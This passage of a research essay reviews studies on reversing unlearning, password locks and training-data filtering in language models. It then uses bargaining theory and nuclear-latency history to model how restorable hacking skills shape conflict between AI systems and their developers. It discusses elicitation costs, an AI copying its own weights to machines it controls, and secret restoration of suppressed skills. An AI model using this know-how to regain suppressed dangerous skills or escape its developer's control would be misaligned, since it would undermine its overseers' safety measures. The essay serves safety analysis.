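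Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 54.6%. The most resistant combination added the new technique to two earlier ones. It lowered the score to 25.9%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 31.6%. In biology, the same combination cut the score from 64.0% to 22.8%, and it recovered only to 26.4%. When the researchers ignored randomly chosen directions instead of the main components, the cybersecurity score recovered to 37.6%, which supports their explanation.

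Chen and colleagues made unlearning more durable in a different way, by setting to zero the weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for the material to be kept. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training data activates the input to that weight, so fine-tuning on the kept material hardly changes the zeroed weights. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material can change them, but even then the method held up fairly well. With the strictest version of the method, the one-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.104 after fine-tuning on both the forgotten and the kept material, compared with 0.742 for RMU.

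This durability came with a decline in the model's other abilities. It scored 0.384 for general usefulness, compared with 0.596 for the model that had never learned the forgotten facts. In a test on Qwen2.5-14B, the same method cut the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%. The combination that Xiao and colleagues tested lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by less than one point in both cybersecurity and biology. A developer can therefore make a suppressed skill hard to restore without necessarily weakening the rest of the model.

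Neither study shows that the knowledge is gone, and the theorem itself implies that a longer effort would recover more.

### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is nothing to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on proxy questions for biothreat knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They remained substantially resistant to fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps, with more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods that suppress knowledge after training.

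By contrast, putting a password lock on a tiny model from the very start made it only two to four times harder to unlock, because the model still learned the skill behind the lock. Whether the model ever learned the material seems to matter more than when the developer intervened.

Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 3,000 books, and for many subjects a party would struggle to assemble that much relevant text. Computing is less of an obstacle, because one modern data-centre GPU can train a 6.9-billion-weight model on that much text within a day. The training takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

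It is also possible to get around the filter more easily by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the information there, for example when a search tool supplied it. A's side may therefore be able to supply missing facts during the fight without retraining A, if it has the documents.

Filtering also seems to do less to a skill that draws on general ability. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%. Most of the skill evidently survived the filtering, presumably because a model that is very good at programming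 can work out much of what was removed.

Knowing that a model was trained without cyberattack material would therefore give a rival only weak evidence that the model is weak. The part of Kimi's skill that someone could restore is also fairly small on this test, about 9.5 points. Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone with suitable data and hardware can try to restore it.

### Computing power and time

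Reversing ordinary suppression takes very little computing power. Das and Roy report that 100 steps of the training that removed knowledge from Qwen3-8B took 11.5 minutes on a single GPU. They do not give a time for restoring it, but 100 steps of fine-tuning with adapters should also take minutes. Larger models would take longer, although their developers have far more GPUs.

Reinforcement learning can take much longer, because each round has to wait for the results of the one before. The time also depends on how long each attempt takes to mark. A computer can check a maths answer almost instantly, but an attempted break-in may need a realistic target and some time to run. If each of 32,000 attempts took one minute and A's side could run only one at a time, marking them would take 22 days. If it could run all 640 attempts in a round at once, the 50 rounds would take 50 minutes to mark. A's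 side can therefore shorten the wait by building many copies of the target, provided it knows what B's machine is like.

These times exclude preparation. Someone first has to suspect the skill is there, gather the examples and check that the restored model works. If A's side has done this in advance, it may be minutes away from a usable skill, while a party that starts when talks break down could be weeks away.

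### Access, expertise and side effects

All the fine-tuning experiments described here assume that the fine-tuner can change the model's weights. A's developer can do this, as can anyone who steals the weights or downloads them if they are public. Other users have to go through a service that fine-tunes the model for them and keeps control of the result.

The operator of such a service can restore the suppression after fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents an unlearning method that produces a set of weight changes the operator can save. Fine-tuning still weakened the unlearning, but adding the saved changes to the fine-tuned model often restored it, and did so more reliably than changes saved from other methods. This takes one addition per weight, which is far less computation than unlearning the material again. The operator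 would have to do this for every model it fine-tunes, and McKinney and colleagues do not guarantee that it always works.

Whether a latent skill belongs to A's side can depend on who controls access to the model. If A's side rents the model from another company, that company can block the fine-tuning, reverse it or switch A off. The skill would be much more dependable for a party that held the same weights on its own machines.

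Expertise is the requirement with the least evidence, because experienced researchers ran all of these experiments and none measured how a beginner would do. Greenblatt and colleagues had difficulty getting PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, to work. They also ran experiments to find out how many times the model should go through the examples. So even a result like "one example was enough" may have taken considerable skill to get. A developer capable of training A presumably has that skill.

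In these experiments, fine-tuning often repaired a model's other abilities, though it can also damage them. Chen and colleagues found that gradient ascent left the one-billion-weight Llama model with a general usefulness score of only 0.199. Fine-tuning on the kept facts raised the score to 0.598 and brought back some of the forgotten text, while fine-tuning on the forgotten facts alone raised it only to 0.359. A party with both kinds of data could recover both the hidden knowledge and the general ability. The score mostly measures how well a model answers factual questions, so it would not show whether fine-tuning had made the model less willing to follow its developer's instructions, which would be a serious side effect in a model that someone has just equipped to attack computers.

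### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for comparing ways of improving a model, called compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with computing power C and then improves it with a further technique, such as fine-tuning or better prompting. Let C′ be the computing power needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as using five times as much computing power in the original training run.

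Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computing power. The fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have, while using about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computing power as the original training.

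Some techniques don't change the model's weights but use more computing power when it runs. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests but took about ten times as much computing power to run. Generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and having a second model choose the best gave a gain of more than 26 but took 200 times as much. A's strength in a fight would therefore depend partly on how much computing power its side could use to run it at the time.

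The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues based them on other researchers' published results, could often calculate only a minimum, and do not have high confidence in any single figure. Each gain also applies only to the test it was measured on. InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

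This unit has a drawback for suppressed skills. If A's developer suppressed its hacking skill more deeply, A would score lower on hacking tests and restoring the skill would produce a larger gain, but the restored A would be no stronger. The ratio measures how misleading A's current performance is. To judge the threat, B would do better to look at C′ itself, the size of the training run an ordinary model would need to match the restored A.

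Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the resources needed to make the improvement. Davidson and colleagues list these separately, counting computing power but not human labour. The newer measure used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in bits, covers only part of what the improvement requires and does not replace compute-equivalent gain. B does not yet have a single number that combines how strong A would become, how soon, and with what resources.

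### From test scores to winning a fight

Most of the models in these experiments had between one and 14 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading models have. It isn't clear whether suppression would be easier or harder to reverse in a larger model. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, but developers may also be able to remove knowledge from them more cleanly.

A model could also regain nearly its original score on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test and still have lost much of its fighting strength. The test measures knowledge about hacking, but breaking into a defended machine takes a long series of correct actions, and small losses in reliability add up. Suppose the original A completed every step of an attack reliably, while the restored A succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot retry. The restored A would complete a five-step attack 59% of the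 time and a 20-step attack 12% of the time.

The tests may also overstate how many examples A would need. The password-locked models needed hundreds of examples to recover on multiple-choice questions but often only one to recover at writing code, and hacking is much more like writing code. So it would be risky for B to treat the number needed on a multiple-choice test as the minimum that A would need.

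The table below shows how much effort it took to bring out a suppressed capability in the cases researchers have measured so far. The order is only approximate because the rows come from different models, tests and budgets.

| Type of suppression | What reversal took in experiments | What would hold a party back |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fine-tuning on very little data, in earlier studies that Greenblatt and colleagues cite | Access to fine-tuning |
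| Password lock added after pretraining | One to a few hundred good examples, or about 32,000 marked attempts where the model sometimes succeeded | Good examples, or a way to recognise success |
| Password lock present from the start | Two to four times as many examples, in tiny models | The same |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 100 examples and 25 steps for more than four fifths of the lost score (Das and Roy) | Some related data |
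| Unlearning confined to the parts that matter most (LOCUS) | 100 examples and 100 steps for about three quarters of the lost score | Some related data and slightly more time |
| Unlearning along minor components | Fine-tuning on most of the forgotten material recovered only 9% to 18% of the lost score (Xiao and colleagues) | Many more training steps, if they work at all |
| Setting selected weights to zero | Little recovery even with the forgotten facts (Chen and colleagues) | Lost general ability, as well as the missing knowledge |
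| Filtering the pretraining data | Substantial resistance to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) | A large body of relevant text, unless documents in the prompt are enough |

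## When latent capability counts as bargaining power

A developer can often restore a suppressed skill, though the difficulty varies widely with the method of suppression and the developer's resources. There are three plausible views of how a restorable skill affects A's bargaining power with B.

On one view, latent capability is power because a desperate agent will use it. Restoring A's hacking skill might damage its other abilities or use up a month's computing budget. Those risks would ordinarily deter A, but not when it is about to lose all its computing power. B should therefore bargain as if A already had the skill. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) gives this view some support. It models a state that could build nuclear weapons but has not, and finds that a rival will sometimes make concessions to keep the state from building them.

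On the opposite view, only expressed capability counts as bargaining power. If talks broke down, A would have to start the fight with the skills it had then. If B can win before A's side finishes retraining A, the latent skill in A's weights doesn't affect the result. Almost any party could also become stronger with enough time and money, and B can't treat every rival as if it already had.

A middle view is that latent capability is power to the extent that A can realize it in time, after subtracting the cost.

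### A model of realizable strength

A small model makes the middle view precise. It is an illustration, not a published result, though closely related models exist in research on arms races.

Let pE be A's chance of winning with its expressed capability, and pL its chance with the latent capability fully restored. Fighting costs A an amount c. If A tries to restore the latent capability, it has probability π of finishing in time to affect the fight. The attempt costs k, including any loss from delay, whether or not it succeeds. As before, all costs are fractions of what the prize is worth to A.

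If A fights as it is, it expects pE − c. If it tries to restore the skill, it expects

πpL + (1 − π)pE − c − k.

A's conflict value is the larger of the two. Trying is worthwhile only if the extra chance of winning, π(pL − pE), is worth more than k, the value A gives up by trying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a similar comparison for a state deciding whether to arm, which pays for each attempt and succeeds only some of the time.

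This example uses the numbers from the opening case, where pE = 0.4, pL = 0.8 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A is prepared if its developer has good training examples, spare GPUs and a tested method. It is partly prepared if the developer still has to collect the examples. It is unprepared if its side has neither examples nor a method and would have to rent the computing power.

| A's situation | π | k | Gain in chance of winning, π(pL − pE) | Realizable strength | A's conflict value | Bargaining range for A's share |
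|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| Partly prepared | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Unprepared | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

The weights are the same in every row. An unprepared A would expect only 0.27 if it tried to restore the skill, so it fights without restoring it and expects 0.30, the same as if it had no latent capability. If B knows this, it can ignore any threat by A to restore the skill during a fight.

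A latent skill can be worth more to A in a settlement than in a fight, if A bargains well. Compared with no preparation, partial preparation raises the minimum A would accept by 0.14 and the most B would concede by 0.24. The difference is k, which A's side gives up to restore the skill, while B faces the whole increase in A's chance of winning. If B can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, A gets only its minimum.

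The two opposing views are special cases of this model. If π is 1 and k is zero, A bargains as if it were already at full strength. If π is zero, or k is 0.4 or more, it bargains on its expressed strength alone.

Desperation lowers k, the cost of restoring the skill relative to the value of the prize. If the prize became twice as valuable to an unprepared A, k would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, and the attempt would become worthwhile. But A's chance of winning would rise only to 0.52, because wanting the prize more does not itself speed up training. It can raise that chance further only by making A's side willing to buy more GPUs or skip some checks.

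The value of π depends heavily on how long the fight lasts, so a skill that hardly matters in a weekend's fight could decide one that lasts a month. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that fails to arm in one period can try again in the next. If A's developer had a 10% chance of restoring the skill each day, the chance that it had succeeded would be about 27% after three days, 61% after nine days and 95% after four weeks.

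π also has to allow for the possibility that the skill isn't there. Suppose that A's side thinks there is an even chance that unlearning removed it completely. For a prepared A, π then falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and its conflict value falls from 0.66 to 0.47.

So far, A and B have divided the prize from scratch, but they may already have an agreement, such as a contract that gives A a fixed share of a data centre. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, study cases in which existing institutions set each side's peacetime share. In their one-period model, a side attacks if its military strength exceeds its share by more than the cost of war. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of war equals the gap between strength and share. Suppose the contract gives A 0.40, in line with its expressed strength, so that it would look balanced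 to anyone who had only watched A perform. With realizable strength in place of military strength, the probability of war is 36% for a prepared A, 14% for a partly prepared A and zero for an unprepared one.

### Whose power it is

π and k depend on who is trying to restore the skill, as well as on the weights. An AI system that cannot retrain itself depends on whoever holds its weights, computing power and data. If A bargains on its own behalf and its owner refuses to retrain it, π is zero and A can expect only 0.30 from a fight. The owner of the same weights, with everything prepared, could expect 0.66.

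The latent skill therefore gives A no leverage over its developer, which can decline to restore it, but it may give the developer considerable leverage over B. If A and its developer want different things, B may do better to negotiate with the developer, or even pay it to stay out of the dispute.

Some methods of elicitation need less help from the owner. A may be able to write itself better prompts, check each step and retry, or use outside tools, if it has enough computing power to run. It could also try to copy its own weights to machines it controls, but that might require the hacking skill that its developer suppressed.

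Other parties may also hold A's weights. If the weights are public, B can download them and restore the skill for itself. A's chance of winning with the skill restored would then probably be well below 0.8.

B may also be wrong about who backs A. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If B makes the same assumption about A, it will estimate π and k from a government's resources, even if that government does not intend to help A.

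### What mobilization adds

Military mobilization resembles restoring a latent skill, since a state spends resources to improve its chance of winning. Slantchev (2004) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that most earlier models fixed that chance in advance. In Slantchev's model, the two sides determine it through their choices during the crisis.

A defender holds a territory and does not know how much a challenger values it. The defender first decides how much to spend on arms. The challenger then either accepts the situation or mobilizes its own forces. After seeing those forces, the defender can give up the territory, attack or stand firm. If it stands firm, the challenger must attack or back down. Neither side recovers its spending on arms. If they fight, each side's chance of winning is roughly its share of their combined forces, adjusted for whether military technology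 favours attack or defence.

Mobilizing is a sunk cost that a challenger with little interest in the territory would not want to pay. It also makes the challenger less likely to back down, because it improves the challenger's chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive.

In one of Slantchev's examples, the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender and somewhere between 0 and 1 to the challenger, and fighting subtracts only 0.01 from the challenger's payoff. The defender spends 0.25 on arms. If the challenger values the territory at less than 0.36, it does nothing. If it values the territory at 0.55 or more, it mobilizes forces worth 0.50 and the defender yields. If its valuation is moderate, between those two values, it mobilizes enough to make fighting worthwhile but not enough to make the defender yield, so war is certain. The overall probability of war is 19%.

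By the time this war starts, the defender can tell from the size of the challenger's forces exactly how much the challenger values the territory. If the defender had known from the start that this value was 0.5, it would have spent 0.37 on arms and the challenger would have backed down.

When war costs the challenger 0.35 instead, the defender spends only 0.07 and there is no risk of war. A challenger that values the territory at 0.33 or more mobilizes, and the defender gives way. About 13% of these challengers are bluffing and would back down if the defender stood firm, but the defender isn't willing to risk it.

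A's strength likewise depends partly on choices its side has yet to make, and those choices also affect what A will accept. A partly prepared A would settle for 0.44 before trying to restore its skill. If it tries and succeeds, it has already incurred k and will accept no less than 0.70. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation, describes mobilization as a hedge because the forces remain useful in war if they fail to deter one. A restored hacking skill would also remain useful in a conflict if it failed to deter one.

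A and B might avoid the wars in the middle of Slantchev's range, because they can divide computing power, while his two states can only keep or give up the whole territory. B could see an army gathering at its border, but it may not see A's developer fine-tuning a model on its own machines. If the fine-tuning takes minutes on one GPU, it is also weak evidence of A's resolve, since a party that hardly cared about the prize could do it too. Slantchev notes that states cannot keep their forces mobilized indefinitely. But A's developer could store the restored weights for years at almost no cost, so a brief crisis could permanently change the balance of power.

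### Why growing strength can provoke an attack

A and B may fight even if B knows that A's skill is in its weights and expects A to restore it. Patell and Guest cite Powell's work on shifting power as the standard example of how bargaining can break down when both sides know everything relevant.

Suppose A is unprepared but will certainly restore its skill within a few months if B leaves it alone, raising its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8. If B attacks at once, it expects 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5. If B waits, A will be able to get 0.7 by fighting, so B can keep at most 0.3. A lasting agreement to split the prize equally would give B the same 0.5 it expects from attacking, and would give A 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it expects if attacked. But once A was stronger, it could demand 0.7, and B has no reason to trust a promise that it won't. B therefore attacks, and the fight wastes 0.2 of the prize.

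In general, B prefers attacking immediately to waiting when the rise in A's strength, pL − pE, is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here, the rise is 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2, so B prefers to attack immediately.

Attacking is better for B than waiting only if it catches A before the skill is ready. If A is prepared, B has a 0.78 chance of losing and can expect only 0.12 from attacking, compared with up to 0.3 from waiting. If A would try to restore the skill during the fight, attacking is better in this example only when A's chance of finishing in time is below one half. A is worst off when it is unprepared, because its latent skill gives B a reason to attack without improving what A could get from a fight today.

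Some researchers doubt that states would start a war for this reason. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability low in absolute terms, though higher for a state preserving a monopoly on human-level AI than for one preventing a rival's monopoly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and says it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over apparently harmless activity. A nuclear war would probably harm the attacker far more than preventing a shift in power would benefit it. Breaking into a rival's servers could do the attacker much less harm, so these judgements are less reassuring about conflicts between AI systems that don't involve nuclear powers.

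The example also assumes that A's strength will rise whatever B does. If A's side can choose, B can threaten to attack as soon as it begins to restore the skill. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) find that when a rival can see every military investment, this kind of threat keeps the peace by deterring investments that would cause large and rapid shifts in power. So a visible attempt to restore the skill should provoke an attack only if A's side doubts the threat or cannot stop the change.

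Sometimes A's side really cannot stop it, as when other researchers publish a better elicitation method that raises π or lowers k.

### Promising not to restore the skill

A could try to commit to leaving the skill alone. Patell and Guest examine a similar problem, in which the United States wants to reassure rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. The United States could stake its reputation on a promise, but it might care much less about its reputation once it was that powerful. Spending money to show good intentions also works poorly, because a state that planned to exploit its power would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the money too.

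Patell and Guest find escrow more promising. Each party hands over assets that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Suppose A and B agree to split the prize equally. An unprepared A could restore the skill and raise its share from 0.5 to 0.7, but doing so would use up 0.15, leaving a net gain of 0.05. A deposit worth slightly more than 0.05 would deter it. If restoring the skill used up only 0.02, the deposit would have to exceed 0.18. The deposit must also be kept where a stronger A could not seize it.

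A's developer could instead remove the skill permanently. B would have to check that A no longer had it, that nobody had since retrained A, and that the developer had no other system with the same skill. Patell and Guest think such claims are very hard to verify. Even a saved copy of A's old weights would defeat the agreement.

Monitoring could make such an agreement enforceable, but access good enough to detect cheating may also show B how to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two sides can always reach a deal if monitoring gives the inspecting side no military advantage. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar military importance, because a warship is large and easy to tell apart from a civilian ship. A fine-tuning run can look much like any other use of GPUs, so B might need close access to the machines it would attack if the deal failed.

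AI systems may have ways to make commitments that states do not. Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* builds on research into computer agents that are transparent to each other. Such agents can make their commitments conditional on one another's, which helps them avoid some failures of cooperation. But a commitment in A's code would not bind A's developer, who could retrain or replace A. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* also warns that strategic pressures could make it risky to adopt cooperative technology while several advanced AI systems are emerging, and that credible commitment faces basic computational obstacles.

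### Paying for restraint

B could offer A concessions in return for not developing the skill. In Spaniel's model, one state makes concessions to its rival as long as the rival doesn't build weapons. If the concessions stopped, the rival would start building, so both states benefit from sharing the money it would have spent on weapons.

Spaniel finds that concessions occur only when the cost of building is neither too low nor too high. The running example gives the same result if we treat the shares and costs as averages over the life of the agreement. If A restored the skill, it could secure 0.7 − k, so B would have to offer A at least that much not to restore it. This would leave B with at most 0.3 + k, which is more than the 0.5 it expects from attacking only if k is above 0.2. If k is above 0.4, A would not restore the skill anyway, so B has no reason to make concessions. At k = 0.3, they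 can agree to give A between 0.4 and 0.5, although A could get only 0.3 by fighting now.

When k is below 0.2, B would rather attack than make concessions. If B can see what A's side is doing, the threat of attack deters A from restoring the skill, and A gets no concession for its potential. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an earlier version of Spaniel's argument, says the costs must be "small enough to be bearable but large enough to be unattractive". A low k therefore helps A in a fight that leaves it time to restore the skill, but can hurt A if B is able to strike first.

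The measured cost of reversing ordinary suppression is often so low that k would be far below 0.2 for any prize worth fighting over. Payment seems more likely when the developer has suppressed the skill deeply or lacks the data to restore it. Even then, B would have to keep paying as long as the threat remained, and other parties might preserve dangerous skills in their own models in the hope of payment.

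A could also give B more of the prize early in exchange for not attacking. Suppose the prize produces benefits over time, and a fraction w of its value comes after A becomes strong. If A gives B everything before then, B gets 1 − w at first and up to 0.3w later. The total can reach at least 0.5 if w is at most 5/7, or about 71%. If more of the value comes later, A cannot offer B enough now to make waiting worthwhile.

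### Restoring the skill quickly or in secret

A's side would not need an agreement if it could restore the skill before B can react. But if both sides keep dangerous skills almost ready, either may have very little time to decide whether the other is about to attack. A developer in a hurry may also skip the tests that would reveal side effects of the fine-tuning.

Secrecy could protect A while it prepares, but it also gives B a reason to act on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro find that states may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal it only when their rivals can no longer stop them. Because the rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence of arming.

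Suppose that B believes with probability r that A is secretly restoring its skill. If B waits, it can keep up to 0.7 if A is not restoring the skill and up to 0.3 if A is, so it can expect at most 0.7 − 0.4r. If B can attack before the skill is ready, it expects 0.5 from doing so in either case, so it attacks when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.55, if B's estimate is accurate, A's side would have left the skill alone in 45% of these attacks. A would find it hard to prove beforehand that the skill had been left alone, because B would expect to see no sign of restoration even if a secret effort were succeeding.

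## What states gained from weapons they could build but had not built

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Nuclear latency is the best-studied real case of bargaining with an unrealized capability. Political scientists have used records going back to the 1940s to study whether it gave states leverage. They disagree, partly because some ask whether latency wins concessions and others ask whether it prevents attacks.

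### What counts as nuclear latency

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) describes making this material as by far the hardest step towards a bomb. Researchers therefore usually call a country latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant but no bomb. Having an ordinary nuclear power station does not by itself make a country latent.

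In a talk about his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) reports finding about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, thirteen of these countries reached only partial latency, meaning they made laboratory quantities of fissile material. Ten reached full latency, with plants that could make enough for at least one bomb, and the other ten built weapons.

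Plants that make bomb material take a long time to build. Countries needed ten years on average to produce significant quantities of the material. Of 18 that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and Iran took 21 years to get a large-scale plant. A country that already has the plants is much closer to a bomb. In 1999, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could build a crude bomb within a year.

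Other governments can often learn about the plants. Countries must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency when they build new nuclear facilities, and some announce their successes, as Argentina did in 1983 after enriching uranium. Intelligence services find others. The United States knew about an Iranian enrichment plant near Qom for three years before revealing it in 2009. Fuhrmann cannot be certain of having found every site, but is more confident about earlier decades because governments have released more documents from them.

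Rivals also learn more from a working plant than from technical skill alone. In the early 1980s, Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb as fast as Argentina. Argentina's active programme worried other states, but Belgium's reprocessing plant had stopped operating in 1974, and Fuhrmann finds no sign that the possibility of a bomb still affected Belgium's dealings with them.

### Burdens without benefits

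In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark compared data on countries' enrichment and reprocessing facilities with military and bargaining outcomes. They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute, so latency did not seem to protect states from attack. But the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on states with latency. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and expected it to do Iran more harm than good.

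An earlier study by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, with a different research design, found that other states were less likely to target latent states. The effect of latency is hard to determine, partly because states do not acquire it at random. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, find that states seek it mainly for security reasons, such as lasting rivalries, and seldom because they need energy. If the states that build these plants already expect trouble, they might have suffered even more attacks without them.

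Whitlark and Mehta are less sceptical about the value of latency in bargaining between allies. A state that relies on a nuclear-armed ally can demand more from that ally for not building its own bomb if it could plausibly build one. West Germany used its latency this way to bargain hard with the United States during the Cold War.

### Volpe's middle range

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) studies how states used latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons they had not built, to compel the United States. Compellence means using a threat to make another party change its behaviour or give something up, while deterrence means using a threat to stop a party from doing something. Japan bargained for the return of Okinawa, South Korea sought the means to make plutonium in order to keep American troops in the country, and North Korea threatened to make plutonium for weapons unless it received energy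 aid.

These threats could work only if the United States believed that the state might build a bomb if its demands were refused but would not if they were met. As a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more believable, but its promise not to build one becomes less believable. Volpe therefore expects latency to be most useful in a middle range. In *Threatening Proliferation*, Volpe (2018) argues that a state enters this range when it first becomes able to produce bomb material. Further progress brings diminishing returns, because nuclear programmes become harder to reverse as they mature and the state has to do more to prove that it will stop.

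The same trade-off applies to A and B. Suppose A restores its hacking skill with probability a if B refuses to pay, and with probability b if B pays. In the running example, restoring the skill could let A cut B's share from 0.7 to 0.3, so paying is worth at most 0.4(a − b) to B.

| A's progress | a | b | Most that B would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from restoring the skill | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Able to restore it with some effort | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
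| Almost finished | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why leverage can fall as capability rises. Once a is close to 1, it can hardly increase, so further progress mostly raises b.

Volpe's evidence comes from case studies. According to New Books Network's summary, *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe's 2023 book covers Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and again finds that a state's bargaining position is best when it can make bomb material. A few cases of states that tried to bargain can show how the trade-off works, but not how often such bargaining succeeds.

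### Fuhrmann's case for a shorter path

Fuhrmann argues that latency can deter in three ways. A state can threaten to build a bomb if a rival challenges it, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. It can threaten to build a bomb and then use it, which is deterrence by delayed attack. Or it can get so close to a bomb that rivals are not sure whether it already has one, which is deterrence by doubt.

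Delay weakens all three. An attacker may hope to win, or to destroy the plants, before the other side has a bomb, and leaders tend to care less about a punishment that might arrive years later. Needing less time to build a bomb reduces both problems. Even so, Fuhrmann accepts that latency is little use against an invasion that could topple a government quickly, unless that government is only days from having a bomb.

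Iraq's experience in 1990 and 1991 shows the difficulty of gaining bargaining power from a weapon that has not been built. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb by April 1991. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might already have one. The coalition attacked anyway and had freed Kuwait by the end of February 1991.

Fuhrmann thinks that successful deterrence requires high stakes as well as working plants, because rivals won't believe that a state would build a bomb over a minor dispute. It also helps if the state's leaders have not committed to building a bomb, because rivals then have less reason to attack first or build weapons of their own. This restraint is essential for deterrence by proliferation.

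To test this, Fuhrmann measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, and whether this changed after one rival gained the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. The analysis used matching, which finds similar pairs to compare, and difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time.

The rivals' foreign policies became 8% to 12% more similar when the newly latent state had a restrained programme, and this effect lasted at least six years. They became 10% to 32% less similar when the state was racing to build a bomb. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024) also analyses fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. Latent states with restrained programmes had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. Latency protected states with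 unrestrained programmes less reliably, and exposed them to preventive attacks and arms races.

These results may partly explain why Mehta and Whitlark found no protection. If latency helps restrained states and harms the others, the average effect could be close to zero. At the midpoints of Fuhrmann's two ranges, a 10% gain and a 21% loss, the effects would almost cancel out if two thirds of latent states were restrained. But voting at the United Nations is not the same as avoiding attack, so this is only a possible explanation.

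Fuhrmann's figures have weaknesses too. States don't choose restraint at random, and those already on better terms with their rivals may have found it easier to choose. The data also record what a latent state was doing, whereas deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. Fuhrmann notes that even Israeli officials have disagreed among themselves about Iran's intentions. Fuhrmann gives more weight to the book's case studies than to its statistics.

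### Where Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree

Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, argues against Volpe that states deter better when they are technologically closer to a bomb, but agrees that a latent state must reassure others. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between compelling and deterring. To win concessions in exchange for restraint, A needs B to believe that conceding will make a difference, so a high b hurts A. To deter an attack by threatening to restore the skill and strike back, A mainly needs B to believe that it could do so in time. A state on the verge of a bomb might therefore be able to deter an invasion even if it would struggle to win concessions for a promise of restraint.

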